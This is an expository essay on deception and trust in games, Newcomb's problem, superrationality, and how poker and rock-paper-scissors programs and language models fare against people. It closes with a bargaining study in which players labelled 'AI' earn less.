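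### When it makes sense to believe people

In his truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) argues that people presume others are honest, and that this is usually sensible because it makes communication efficient and does little harm as long as lies are rare. Levine also points out that people recognize truths better than lies, so their accuracy depends on the share of lies, and results from an even mix of truths and lies don't carry over to ordinary life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

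Their averages show how much the mix matters. Suppose someone always recognizes 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies. If *p* is the share of statements that are lies, she judges correctly

0.61 × (1 − *p*) + 0.47 × *p*

of the time, while a person who believes everything is right 1 − *p* of the time. Her own judgment does better only if more than about 45 percent of statements are lies. If 10 percent are lies, she is right 60 percent of the time and the believer is right 90 percent of the time. In practice she would probably become less suspicious if she met fewer lies, which would narrow the gap.

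This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If 2 percent of statements are lies, she should rely on her own judgment only when believing a lie does at least 41 times as much harm as doubting a truth. Few everyday lies do that much harm, but a lie from an ally who is about to invade might.

Researchers disagree about how people come to believe so much of what they are told. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares truth-default theory, in which people passively accept statements until something triggers suspicion, with the adaptive lie detector account, in which they weigh all the information they have by how informative they think it is. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers seem to fit the adaptive account better, since they were wary at first and became more trusting as evidence built up. But the experimenters had told them that most senders lie half of the time, which could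 have triggered their suspicion.

Either way, a receiver who relies on how often people lie in general will do well with ordinary statements but badly when a liar has chosen when to lie. Ettinger and Jehiel's game shows how many such receivers a patient deceiver needs. The table gives the deceiver's points over the first five periods, assuming that a cautious receiver chooses 0.5 in the fifth period and that every receiver chooses 0.5 after catching him in a lie.

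| Sender's plan | Against a receiver who reasons from averages | Against a cautious receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Lie in the first period, then at random | 236 | 236 |
| Tell the truth four times, then lie | 441 | 161 |

Building trust in order to deceive later is profitable if more than 27 percent of receivers reason from averages. If the fifth period counts *w* times as much as each of the others, the required share is about 134/*w* percent. With a weight of ten, about 13 percent is enough, but if every period counts the same, the tactic is unprofitable even if all receivers reason from averages.

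A deceiver who knows these shares doesn't need to know anything about the individual receiver except whether someone has already tried the same trick on her. In the last two games of the version in which receivers knew what senders earned, only 13 percent of receivers who had already encountered the patient tactic still trusted the sender more and more through the fifth period, well below the 27 percent the deceiver needs.

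## Newcomb's problem and reasoning about being predicted

Ettinger and Jehiel's patient senders did well because they predicted when receivers would trust them. A person who suspects that someone has predicted her behavior has to decide whether the prediction should change what she does. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

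In Newcomb's problem, a player sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box. She can take only the closed box or take both. A predictor with a very good record has already guessed what she will do. It put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Her choice now cannot change what is in the closed box.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
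|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two answers

Evidential decision theory favors taking only the closed box, because that would be the better news: it suggests that the predictor foresaw this and put in the million. If the predictor is right with probability *R* whatever she chooses, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*R* on average, and taking both is worth

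1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *R*)

If the predictor's accuracy, *R*, is 90 percent, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that taking one box pays more on average whenever *R* exceeds 50.05 percent, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

Causal decision theory considers only the effects of her choice, and she can't affect whether the million is in the box. In both columns of the table she gets $1,000 more by taking both, so the theory recommends both boxes however accurate the predictor is. (If she heard about the game before the prediction, she would gain by binding herself to take one box, and causal decision theory would recommend that too, because her commitment could still influence the predictor.)

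The predictor doesn't have to be supernatural. In one of Neal's invented examples, 80 percent of players belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 percent do. A predictor who knows only a player's group can be right 77 percent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. But if the player knows her group and what the predictor expects of it, she can work out what is probably in the box before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the contents, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes.

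### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Two people who think alike are in a similar position to the player and the predictor, because each one's choice is a clue to the other's. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used this idea to argue for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) compares rational players to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, although neither influences the other. He argues that if reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, all perfectly rational players will make the same choice. They then only have to compare a world in which everyone cooperates with one in which everyone defects, and they will cooperate.

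Hofstadter called such players superrational. Fourny (2017) describes them as considering only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same choice, so they don't always reach a Nash equilibrium.

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting anyone, and he paired that choice with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

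Five of the first seven replies Hofstadter describes were to defect, and one of the two cooperators had chosen by flipping a coin. One friend who defected said that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, which is the causal argument for taking both boxes. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for showing that cooperation pays in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single one. The writer Martin Gardner said the game was like Newcomb's problem, and defected with regret.

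Hofstadter complained that nearly all of his friends had missed the critical step, but their disagreement is also evidence against taking it. If *p* is the chance that another friend makes the same choice as you, whichever you make, cooperating earns 3*p* per friend on average and defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Among the seven replies, only 52 percent of the possible pairs match. Seven people are a tiny sample, but their choices don't seem to have been nearly similar enough for the argument to work, even though they were all clever and had the same letter.

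### When the other player's choice is unknown

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested whether people cooperate for reasons like Hofstadter's. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments so that AI systems can take part in them, reports that 80 Princeton undergraduates each played 40 one-shot games, six of them prisoner's dilemmas. Depending on the version of the dilemma, the student didn't know what the other player had chosen, knew that he had cooperated, or knew that he had defected.

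Students cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they did. Some who would defect if they knew the choice, whichever it was, cooperated when they didn't know it.

Most of the explanations that work in bargaining games don't easily account for this. A student who wants to repay kindness should cooperate most when she knows that the other player has been kind. A student who can reason only a step or two should still see that defecting pays more whatever the other player does, because she doesn't need to predict his choice.

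Shafir and Tversky attribute this to quasi-magical thinking. People act as if their choice could influence something it can't, even though they wouldn't say they believed this. The student cooperates as though that would make the other player cooperate, and stops once she knows what he did.

Tversky and Shafir offered a simpler explanation the same year in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). They suggest that people facing uncertainty are often reluctant to think through what they would want under each possible outcome. When people became aware of those preferences, they chose consistently. On this account, the student who cooperates may have no theory about influence and may simply not have noticed that she would defect either way.

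Joachim Krueger, Theresa DiDonato and David Freestone argue in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) that people cooperate to the extent that they expect others to respond to the situation as they do. A player who is inclined to cooperate takes this as a sign that the other player will too, which makes cooperating look better. Krueger and his colleagues consider this reasoning rational under evidential decision theory. The reasoning can also explain Shafir and Tversky's result, because a player who already knows the other's choice can't learn anything about it from her own.

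Some of the evidence for projection is correlational. In *Social projection and person perception in experimental games*, Krueger says that the more strongly people project their choices onto others, the more likely they are to cooperate. *Perceptions of Self and Other* likewise found that players who projected their own attitudes cooperated more. But this correlation could also arise if people first expect cooperation and then cooperate because they think it fair. Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone designed a modified prisoner's dilemma to separate their account from its rivals, and they report that the data from three studies support only projection. They also concede that the players' actual choices are uncorrelated, since the players act independently, and that the link exists only in what each player expects.

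These accounts all imply that a selfish opponent should keep his choice secret until the other player has made hers, so he doesn't need to know which account is right.

### The program that did not exist

After the other games, Shafir and Tversky gave 40 participants a version of Newcomb's problem. They said a program recently developed at MIT had analyzed each participant's earlier choices and predicted the next one. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. So far, they claimed, 92 percent of people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both boxes.

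From these figures, an evidential reasoner would expect an average of 230 points from taking only Box B and 62.5 from taking both boxes. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took only Box B. Shafir and Tversky again attributed this to quasi-magical thinking.

Neal argues that this wasn't a true Newcomb problem. The experimenters had invented the program and its record. The stakes were only about a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than the money and had little reason to question the claim or think for long. It is also unclear whether each participant had good reason to believe the stated accuracy applied to her in particular. The program was also supposedly better at predicting one choice than the other, though Neal considers this a minor flaw.

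The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised a different objection. If participants thought the program had detected their initial inclination, a participant who was aware of her inclination already had all the evidence about the prediction that her choice could give her, so evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. Neal accepts the logic but sees little reason to think participants believed this.

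The invented record is less of a problem for psychological conclusions than for philosophical ones, because participants apparently believed it. The short time and low stakes are more serious problems, because they make it hard to tell whether participants had thought the choice through or had just taken the hint that people who chose Box B did well.

A real program could have predicted people's choices reasonably well. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier choices would have correctly predicted 70 percent of the people who took one box and 71 percent of those who took both. These figures are probably too high, since they picked the rule using the same 40 people. But with these payoffs, the two decision theories disagree at any accuracy above 54 percent.

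### Magazine readers, philosophers and the public

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects earlier results and adds two online studies. The oldest figures come from 1974, when *Scientific American* printed Gardner's discussion of the problem and asked readers for their opinion. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about the problem in a survey published in 2020.

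| Who answered | Number of people | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine readers | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| Philosophers | – | 31% | 40% |
| First online study | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Second online study | 92 | 34% | 66% |

The philosophers' figures don't add up to 100 because the rest were undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or held another view. Among those who took a side, about 44 percent favored one box, a much smaller share than among the magazine readers. This gap doesn't show that training in philosophy turns people into two-boxers, because the magazine readers weren't a cross-section of the public. They had chosen to write in after reading an argument for each side. Also, in the second online study, non-philosophers favored both boxes more heavily than the philosophers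 did.

The online studies used a version of the problem without boxes, in which participants imagined a game show host offering them $1,000. A machine had predicted whether they would take the money, and if the prediction was that they would refuse, the show had already put $1 million in their bank account. The machine had made 2 million predictions without a mistake.

The second study differed from the first in three ways. It added a sentence explaining that the machine based its prediction on information it had collected before the show, to discourage the idea that a choice could cause an earlier prediction. It also asked four comprehension questions instead of two and recruited people through a different website.

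The researchers think the comprehension questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the prediction came from, and most of their participants still took one box. The first study asked only what people would receive if the machine was right, which draws attention to the million for refusing and the $1,000 for accepting. The second was designed to also cover the cases where the machine was wrong. Someone who thinks about those cases can see that her choice doesn't affect whether the million is there.

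One proposed explanation is that people use a rule of thumb that if two things almost always go together, one causes the other. The rule works well in everyday life, but Newcomb's problem is designed to make it fail. The effect of the questions also fits Tversky and Shafir's idea that people choose differently once they have thought through each case.

Because the three changes were made together, however, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also excluded about 71 percent of their recruits in each study, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding. Those who passed the longer test in the second study may already have been more careful readers. They may even have learned the causal argument from the questions, much as Johnson and colleagues' bargainers learned backward induction from instruction.

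### Good news and good choices

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes but would be pleased to learn she had taken only one, because she would then almost certainly be rich. To see whether ordinary two-boxers think this way, the researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made.

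| | Would prefer to learn they took one box | Would prefer to learn they took both |
|---|---|---|
| First study, chose one box | 76 | 8 |
| First study, chose both | 6 | 9 |
| Second study, chose one box | 30 | 1 |
| Second study, chose both | 5 | 56 |

In the second study, only 5 of the 61 two-boxers gave the causal theorist's answer. Most people wanted to learn that they had done what they had just said they would do. Some may have wanted to seem consistent, or taken the question to be about whether they stood by their choice. Still, the result is little evidence that two-boxers took both boxes because they had separated the news value of an act from its effects. One-boxers' answers agree with evidential decision theory, which doesn't distinguish the two, but one-boxers who were just being consistent would have given the same answers.

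### An AI that only claimed to predict

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran the largest experiment on the problem, with 1,305 participants in four online studies. In the studies with real money, Box A always held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that nobody could change what was in Box B. They were not told how accurate the AI was, and it did not actually make any predictions.

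For comparison, other participants read that a random device had chosen the contents of Box B. A third study used imagined situations. In one, people decided whether to accept a second job interview when another company had already made its decision by predicting whether candidates would look elsewhere. The table shows how many people gave up the sure gain.

| | Random device or no prediction | AI | Human expert |
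|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 26% | 41% | – |
| Second study, no contact with the device or AI beforehand | 15% | 45% | – |
| Second study, some contact beforehand | 15% | 42% | – |
| Third study, imagined situations | 11% | 27% | 37% |

In the first two studies combined, the odds of taking only Box B were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with the random device (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Chatting with the AI beforehand made no clear difference. People who knew more about AI were more likely to take only Box B, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the effect.

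Naito and Shirado say that over 40 percent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behavior. That figure seems too high, because 15 to 26 percent of people gave up the dollar even with the random device, when no one claimed to have predicted anything. Those people may have misread the rules or felt like gambling. Compared with the random device, the AI raised the share who gave up the dollar by 15 percentage points in the first study and about 28 in the second.

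### Testing the evidential explanation

Naito and Shirado think that the AI made people reason evidentially. If so, their choices should depend on how accurate they thought it was. If *p* is that accuracy, taking only Box B is worth 3*p* dollars on average to an evidential reasoner, and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*). One box is better if

3*p* > 4 − 3*p*

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. The bar is much higher than in the original problem because the sure dollar is a third of the possible prize instead of a thousandth.

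In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent on average. At that accuracy, the expected value is $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both, so taking both is the better choice under evidential as well as causal decision theory. The average participant therefore wasn't facing a true Newcomb problem, in which the better choice depends on the theory.

Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' estimates of the AI's accuracy. If a large group had trusted the AI much more than average and chosen one box for evidential reasons, one-boxers' estimates should have been clearly higher.

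The test isn't decisive, because participants stated only how often the AI would foresee the choice they had made. An evidential reasoner also needs to estimate how often it would foresee the opposite choice. A one-boxer who said 62 percent would still be reasoning correctly if she thought the AI would foresee a decision to take both boxes more than 71 percent of the time. Participants also gave their estimates after choosing, so their choices could have influenced them.

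Naito and Shirado explain the missing difference by adding a second factor, how much people expect their eventual choice to match the one they anticipate making. Someone may believe that the AI has foreseen her intention and still think she is free to depart from it. A model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best, but only slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone. Under the mixed model, the probability that the AI increased evidential reasoning was 82.6 percent, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive.

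In the fourth study, people chose five times and saw the result after each round. For half, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the share who did so stayed about the same. For the rest, it always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. One-boxing fell in this group, but 31 percent still took only Box B in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15 percent in the second study who took only Box B with a random device. But those people chose only once, so we don't know how many would have kept taking only Box B over five rounds.

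### Theory, muddle or deference

A few people clearly reason like evidential decision theorists. One of Naito and Shirado's participants said she would normally have taken the safe option, but that if the AI was highly accurate, the only way to get the most money was to commit to Box B.

Others misunderstood the game. Some one-boxers said they expected the AI to predict a cautious choice, so they took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B was empty and they earned nothing. These comments were selected, so they don't show how common either kind of reasoning was.

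Deference to a predictor is part of the explanation, since just mentioning one changed many people's choices, and a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than an AI. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because two thirds of participants in the second online game-show study took the $1,000 even though the machine had never been wrong in 2 million predictions. People seem to defer mainly when they haven't looked closely at what would happen if the predictor were wrong.

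Confusion about causes therefore seems the most likely explanation for most one-boxing, with a predictor's apparent authority making the mistake more tempting. A better test would combine the two designs by showing everyone all four outcomes, varying the predictor's stated accuracy around the point where evidential reasoners should switch, and asking what people expect to find in the box after each choice. Evidential reasoners would switch near that point, while people who were merely confused would mostly take both boxes once they had seen the outcomes.

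Someone could exploit one-boxing without predicting anything. Given the choices people made in the second study, he could have claimed to have an AI, left Box B empty every time and paid out about 57 cents per person, compared with 85 cents if he had claimed to use a random device. By the fifth round of the repeated game, the payout with the AI claim would have risen to about 69 cents, as more people learned to take the dollar.

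## Machines against people in rock-paper-scissors and poker

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can protect herself against any predictor by choosing at random. If she picks each option with equal probability, even an opponent who has studied all her past choices will win, lose and tie equally often.

### Why equilibrium play cannot lose

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each option with probability one third, and it scores 0 on average against any opponent.

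A similar guarantee holds in every two-player zero-sum game. In a Nash equilibrium, Ben can't gain by changing his strategy while Anna keeps hers. Since Anna can lose only what Ben gains, his changes can't make her worse off. If the rules favor neither side, or the players take turns in the better seat, Anna can't lose on average by keeping to her equilibrium strategy, however well Ben plays (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*).

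The argument fails when both players can lose at once. A responder who rejects a one-cent offer in the $10 ultimatum game gives up a cent and costs the proposer $9.99, so the equilibrium strategy doesn't protect the proposer.

Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random never wins on average either, because every choice does equally well against her. In more complicated games, some choices lose money against equilibrium play. A poker player who folds an unbeatable hand gives away the pot whatever her opponent's strategy. An equilibrium player profits from such mistakes without having to look for them.

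### The risk of exploiting a habit

Suppose Ben plays rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each. Anna's best response is to play paper every time. She then wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent, which earns her 0.1 points per round, or 30 points over 300 rounds. But if Ben notices, he can switch to scissors and win every round.

| Anna's strategy | Points per round while Ben keeps his habit | Points per round if Ben plays the best response |
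|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 40%, rock and scissors 30% each | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| Always paper | +0.10 | −1.00 |

Exploiting Ben more cautiously doesn't give Anna better odds, because in both of the lower rows she risks ten times what she stands to gain. If *q* is the chance that Ben hasn't noticed, playing paper pays only if

0.1*q* − (1 − *q*) > 0

which means that *q* must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

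Anna also has to discover the habit. A player who chooses at random could easily play rock 40 times in 100 rounds, so she needs roughly 200 rounds to distinguish a 40 percent share from chance. Brown and Sandholm likewise say that, outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too much data to compete with people.

### How well people randomize

Some habits are more profitable to exploit and don't show up in how often a player chooses each option. Suppose Ben plays each option equally often overall, but after a win he repeats his choice half the time and switches to each of the others a quarter of the time. When he has just won with rock, Anna earns 0.25 points on average by playing paper.

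People do have habits of this kind. In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013) had 12 groups of six people in China play 300 rounds for cash, with a computer randomly pairing the members of each group anew every round. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also used random pairing and found that the mix of choices in a group tended to cycle through the three options. They could explain this by assuming that a person's chance of changing choice depends on whether they have just won, tied or lost. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (2019), a review, compares this pattern to "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known rule in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but notes that nobody has yet explained how people's habits develop as they learn.

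### Penalty kicks

Professional athletes have more practice at being unpredictable. In a soccer penalty kick, the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose a side at about the same time, and one player's success is the other's failure. The table shows hypothetical chances of scoring for a kicker who is better on one side.

| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's stronger side | Goalkeeper dives to the weaker side |
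|---|---|---|
| Kick to the stronger side | 70% | 95% |
| Kick to the weaker side | 95% | 60% |

In equilibrium, both players choose the stronger side about 58 percent of the time, and the kicker scores on about 80 percent of his kicks to either side. The two scoring rates must be equal, because otherwise he could gain by kicking more to the side where he scores more often. Equilibrium play also has no pattern from one kick to the next.

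Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found both in professional matches. ("Minimax" is another name for equilibrium play in these games.) He later reported the same for Diego Maradona's career, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021). A single player's penalties are probably too few to reveal small departures from equilibrium, though. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professionals play a laboratory game with the same structure as one from their sport. The professionals stayed close to equilibrium, in sharp contrast to college students. The economist John Wooders has disputed this result.

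Other evidence is mixed. In a student paper at the University of Essex, Sentana Lledo found equal success rates on penalties when counting only left and right, but not with more options. Wooders and Mark Walker found that tennis players in Grand Slam tournaments won about equally often with different serves but switched between them too often, as people do in laboratory experiments. A later study of more tennis matches found no such pattern. Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt concluded from baseball and American football that professionals do not play minimax.

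Penalty kicks may be an unusually easy test of unpredictability. A kicker often waits days or weeks for his next penalty and then faces a different goalkeeper, so he has little temptation to alternate sides. A kicker who is unpredictable in penalties might not stay so for 300 quick rounds against a machine that remembers every choice.

### Fifteen bots

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared people with language models over 300 such rounds. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul, in which 411 people played against simple bots. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The game was therefore not strictly zero-sum, but random play still averaged two thirds of a point per round against every opponent.

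Seven of the 15 bots followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time. One cycled from rock to paper to scissors, and another copied the person's last choice. The hardest of the seven chose according to the last result and its own previous change of move. The other eight bots adapted to the person they were playing. They kept counts of the person's habits, used them to predict the next choice and played whatever would beat it. Even the most elaborate needed only 27 running counts.

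Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each bot in late 2025. The table compares how often the players won.

| Opponent | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest fixed-rule bots | Well above chance | Above people | Well above chance |
| Two harder fixed-rule bots | Near chance | Above people | Near chance |
| Hardest fixed-rule bot | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
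| Two hardest adaptive bots | Below chance | Slightly above chance | Below chance |

The three stronger models recognized patterns sooner than people did, but people eventually won at a similar rate. People presumably caught up mainly against the simplest bots, since they hardly beat the harder ones at all. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, got worse as the games went on. Language models have improved quickly at this task. GPT-4 still did worse than people in a 2024 study with ten-round games.

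The conditions were not quite equal. Before every choice, the models received a complete record of the game and were told to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round and apparently had to remember the earlier ones. However, people had been told that the bots' strategies were fixed, and the models had not.

### What "deeper" means

Wang and colleagues modeled each player's choices with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises programs. The system favored simple programs that predicted the player's next choice well. For each player, the researchers then studied the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

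All of these programs learn how well each choice has worked and use the opponent's past moves to predict the next one. They differ most in what they record about the opponent.

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Size of the record |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT OSS 120B | How often he plays each option | 3 numbers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often he plays each option after each previous choice | 9 numbers |
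| GPT 5.1 | How often he plays each option after each pair of previous choices | 27 numbers |

Three numbers, one for each option, don't help predict the bot that cycles through the options, because it plays each equally often. Nine numbers, one for each pair of consecutive moves, capture the fact that paper nearly always follows rock. People could still beat this bot, because their program also learns which choices pay off after each combination of the two players' last moves. But it learns only from the choices they made, while the models' programs also calculate what the other choices would have earned.

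Wang and colleagues conclude that the leading models can show deeper strategic behavior than people. "Deeper" here means keeping a more detailed record of the opponent, not taking more steps of reasoning. All the programs are level 1, since they predict the opponent's move without considering that the opponent may be predicting theirs. This would explain why everyone struggled against the adaptive bots. To beat one, a player has to work out which move the bot will predict and then counter the bot's planned reply.

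The programs fit the choices well, but people may not think this way. Fitting one program to 411 people could also hide a minority who track much more, as Wang and colleagues expect experts to do. Whether or not people think like the programs, the adaptive bots' results show that a program with a few dozen counters can exploit the average person.

### How a program learns poker

A program can play poker well without any information about its opponent. In no-limit Texas hold'em, players combine two private cards with five shared ones and bet in four rounds. They can bet as much as they have, and a player who won't match a bet must give up the hand. A player with weak cards can therefore win by betting as though they were strong.

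Suppose there is $100 in the pot and Anna bets another $100 in the last round. Ben must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling with a hand that beats only a bluff breaks even if one in three of these bets is a bluff. He should fold such hands if she bluffs less often and call with them if she bluffs more often. In equilibrium, she bluffs in one of every three bets, which leaves him indifferent between calling and folding.

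Programs find such balances throughout the game by using counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against a copy of itself, choosing its moves at random at first. After each game, it calculates how much better or worse every other choice would have done.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the program plays rock and loses a point to its copy, which plays paper. Paper would have scored 1 point more and scissors 2 points more. The program adds these differences, called "regrets", to a running total for each option. In the simplest version, it then chooses among the options in proportion to their positive totals, so in the next round it plays scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third. In poker, the program repeats this for every decision in the hand, including those it would have faced if it had chosen differently.

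In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies so far approaches an equilibrium, even if the latest strategy keeps changing. As the average regret shrinks towards zero, each side's average strategy gets close to a best response to the other's, so neither side could do much better by switching.

### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, used this method to build Libratus, a program that plays the two-player game. The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to visit. Libratus first solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bets, then worked out more detailed strategies during play for the situations that arose.

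In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists, who shared a $200,000 prize fund. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports total winnings of $1,766,250 in chips. Libratus beat each of the four specialists.

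Libratus did not learn from human games, and it mostly did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes. Brown and Sandholm avoided such exploitation because a program that adapts to an opponent's mistakes can itself be exploited when the opponent changes tactics. Each night, Libratus did use the specialists' most common bet sizes to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill, but the new strategies were meant to work against anyone.

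A program without this protection may win only at first. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, perhaps because those programs' training methods did not guarantee equilibrium play.

### Six players

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which plays poker against five opponents. With six players, the guarantee no longer applies, even though gains and losses still add up to zero. If one opponent makes a mistake, the money may go to a third player, and Anna may lose some of hers too.

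Even players who all want to play an equilibrium may fail to reach one. In the Lemonade Stand Game, several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently picks an equilibrium and takes her place in it, they will probably not be evenly spaced. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

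Pluribus learned through a form of counterfactual regret minimization, without human data, and did not adapt to its opponents. Computing its basic strategy took eight days and would have cost about $144 at the time. Brown and Sandholm tested it in two experiments of 10,000 hands each, against professionals who had each won more than $1 million.

| | Average win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | Standard error |
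|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 32 | 15 |

These results are less certain than those for Libratus. The first experiment tested only whether Pluribus was winning, and an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval would just include zero. The second used only two professionals, and the margin against one of them could have been luck. But Pluribus came out ahead in both, and its results stayed fairly steady in the first, which suggests that the professionals had not found a weakness. No theorem rules out such a weakness, so they might have found one with more time.

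### Language models at poker

Language models can explain good poker strategy but often fail to apply it. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair. Li, Wang and Huang tested models against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium. They then gave the models PokerSkill, a system that analyzes each situation, supplies relevant advice written by expert players and narrows the choice to reasonable moves.

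The table shows results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose about 750.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |

PokerSkill cut the losses by 49 to 61 percent. With it, all three models lost less than Slumbot, an older poker program that lost 194 per hand to GTO Wizard. Li and colleagues stress that their method needs neither extra training nor a program that computes equilibria during play. But the experts who wrote the advice had studied such programs, so the models still benefited indirectly from those programs.

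*Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) reports that language models trained specifically for card games came close to strong game programs but took longer to choose their moves.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing comparison of language models by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle. Its ten games include two-player no-limit hold'em. The ratings are based on the models' wins, draws and losses against each other, so they don't show how well any of the models would do against people.

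## Machines against people in bargaining and Diplomacy

Equilibrium play doesn't protect players in bargaining as it does in two-player poker, because the other side can hurt them by refusing a deal. Refusing hurts the other side too, but people often refuse anyway, even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

### How people can hurt an equilibrium player

With three or more players, people can also team up against one of the others. Suppose three players have 12 points to divide, and any two of them can decide the split. If a machine proposes 4 points each, the other two can take 6 each and leave it with nothing. That split isn't stable, because the machine can offer one of them 7 and keep 5. For every possible division, some pair of players could both get more by agreeing on a different one, so a player's earnings depend heavily on whom the others choose as a partner.

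*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) used this game to test whether people treat machines as worse partners. In the experiment, 2,234 Americans played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. Every player was a person, but the screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players couldn't see their own label.

In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less per round than players with the human label. They were part of 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for players with the human label, but about 71 percent of the earnings gap came from getting smaller shares of the agreements they joined. When players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The penalty was about as large when the instructions described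 the AI as acting on behalf of a person.

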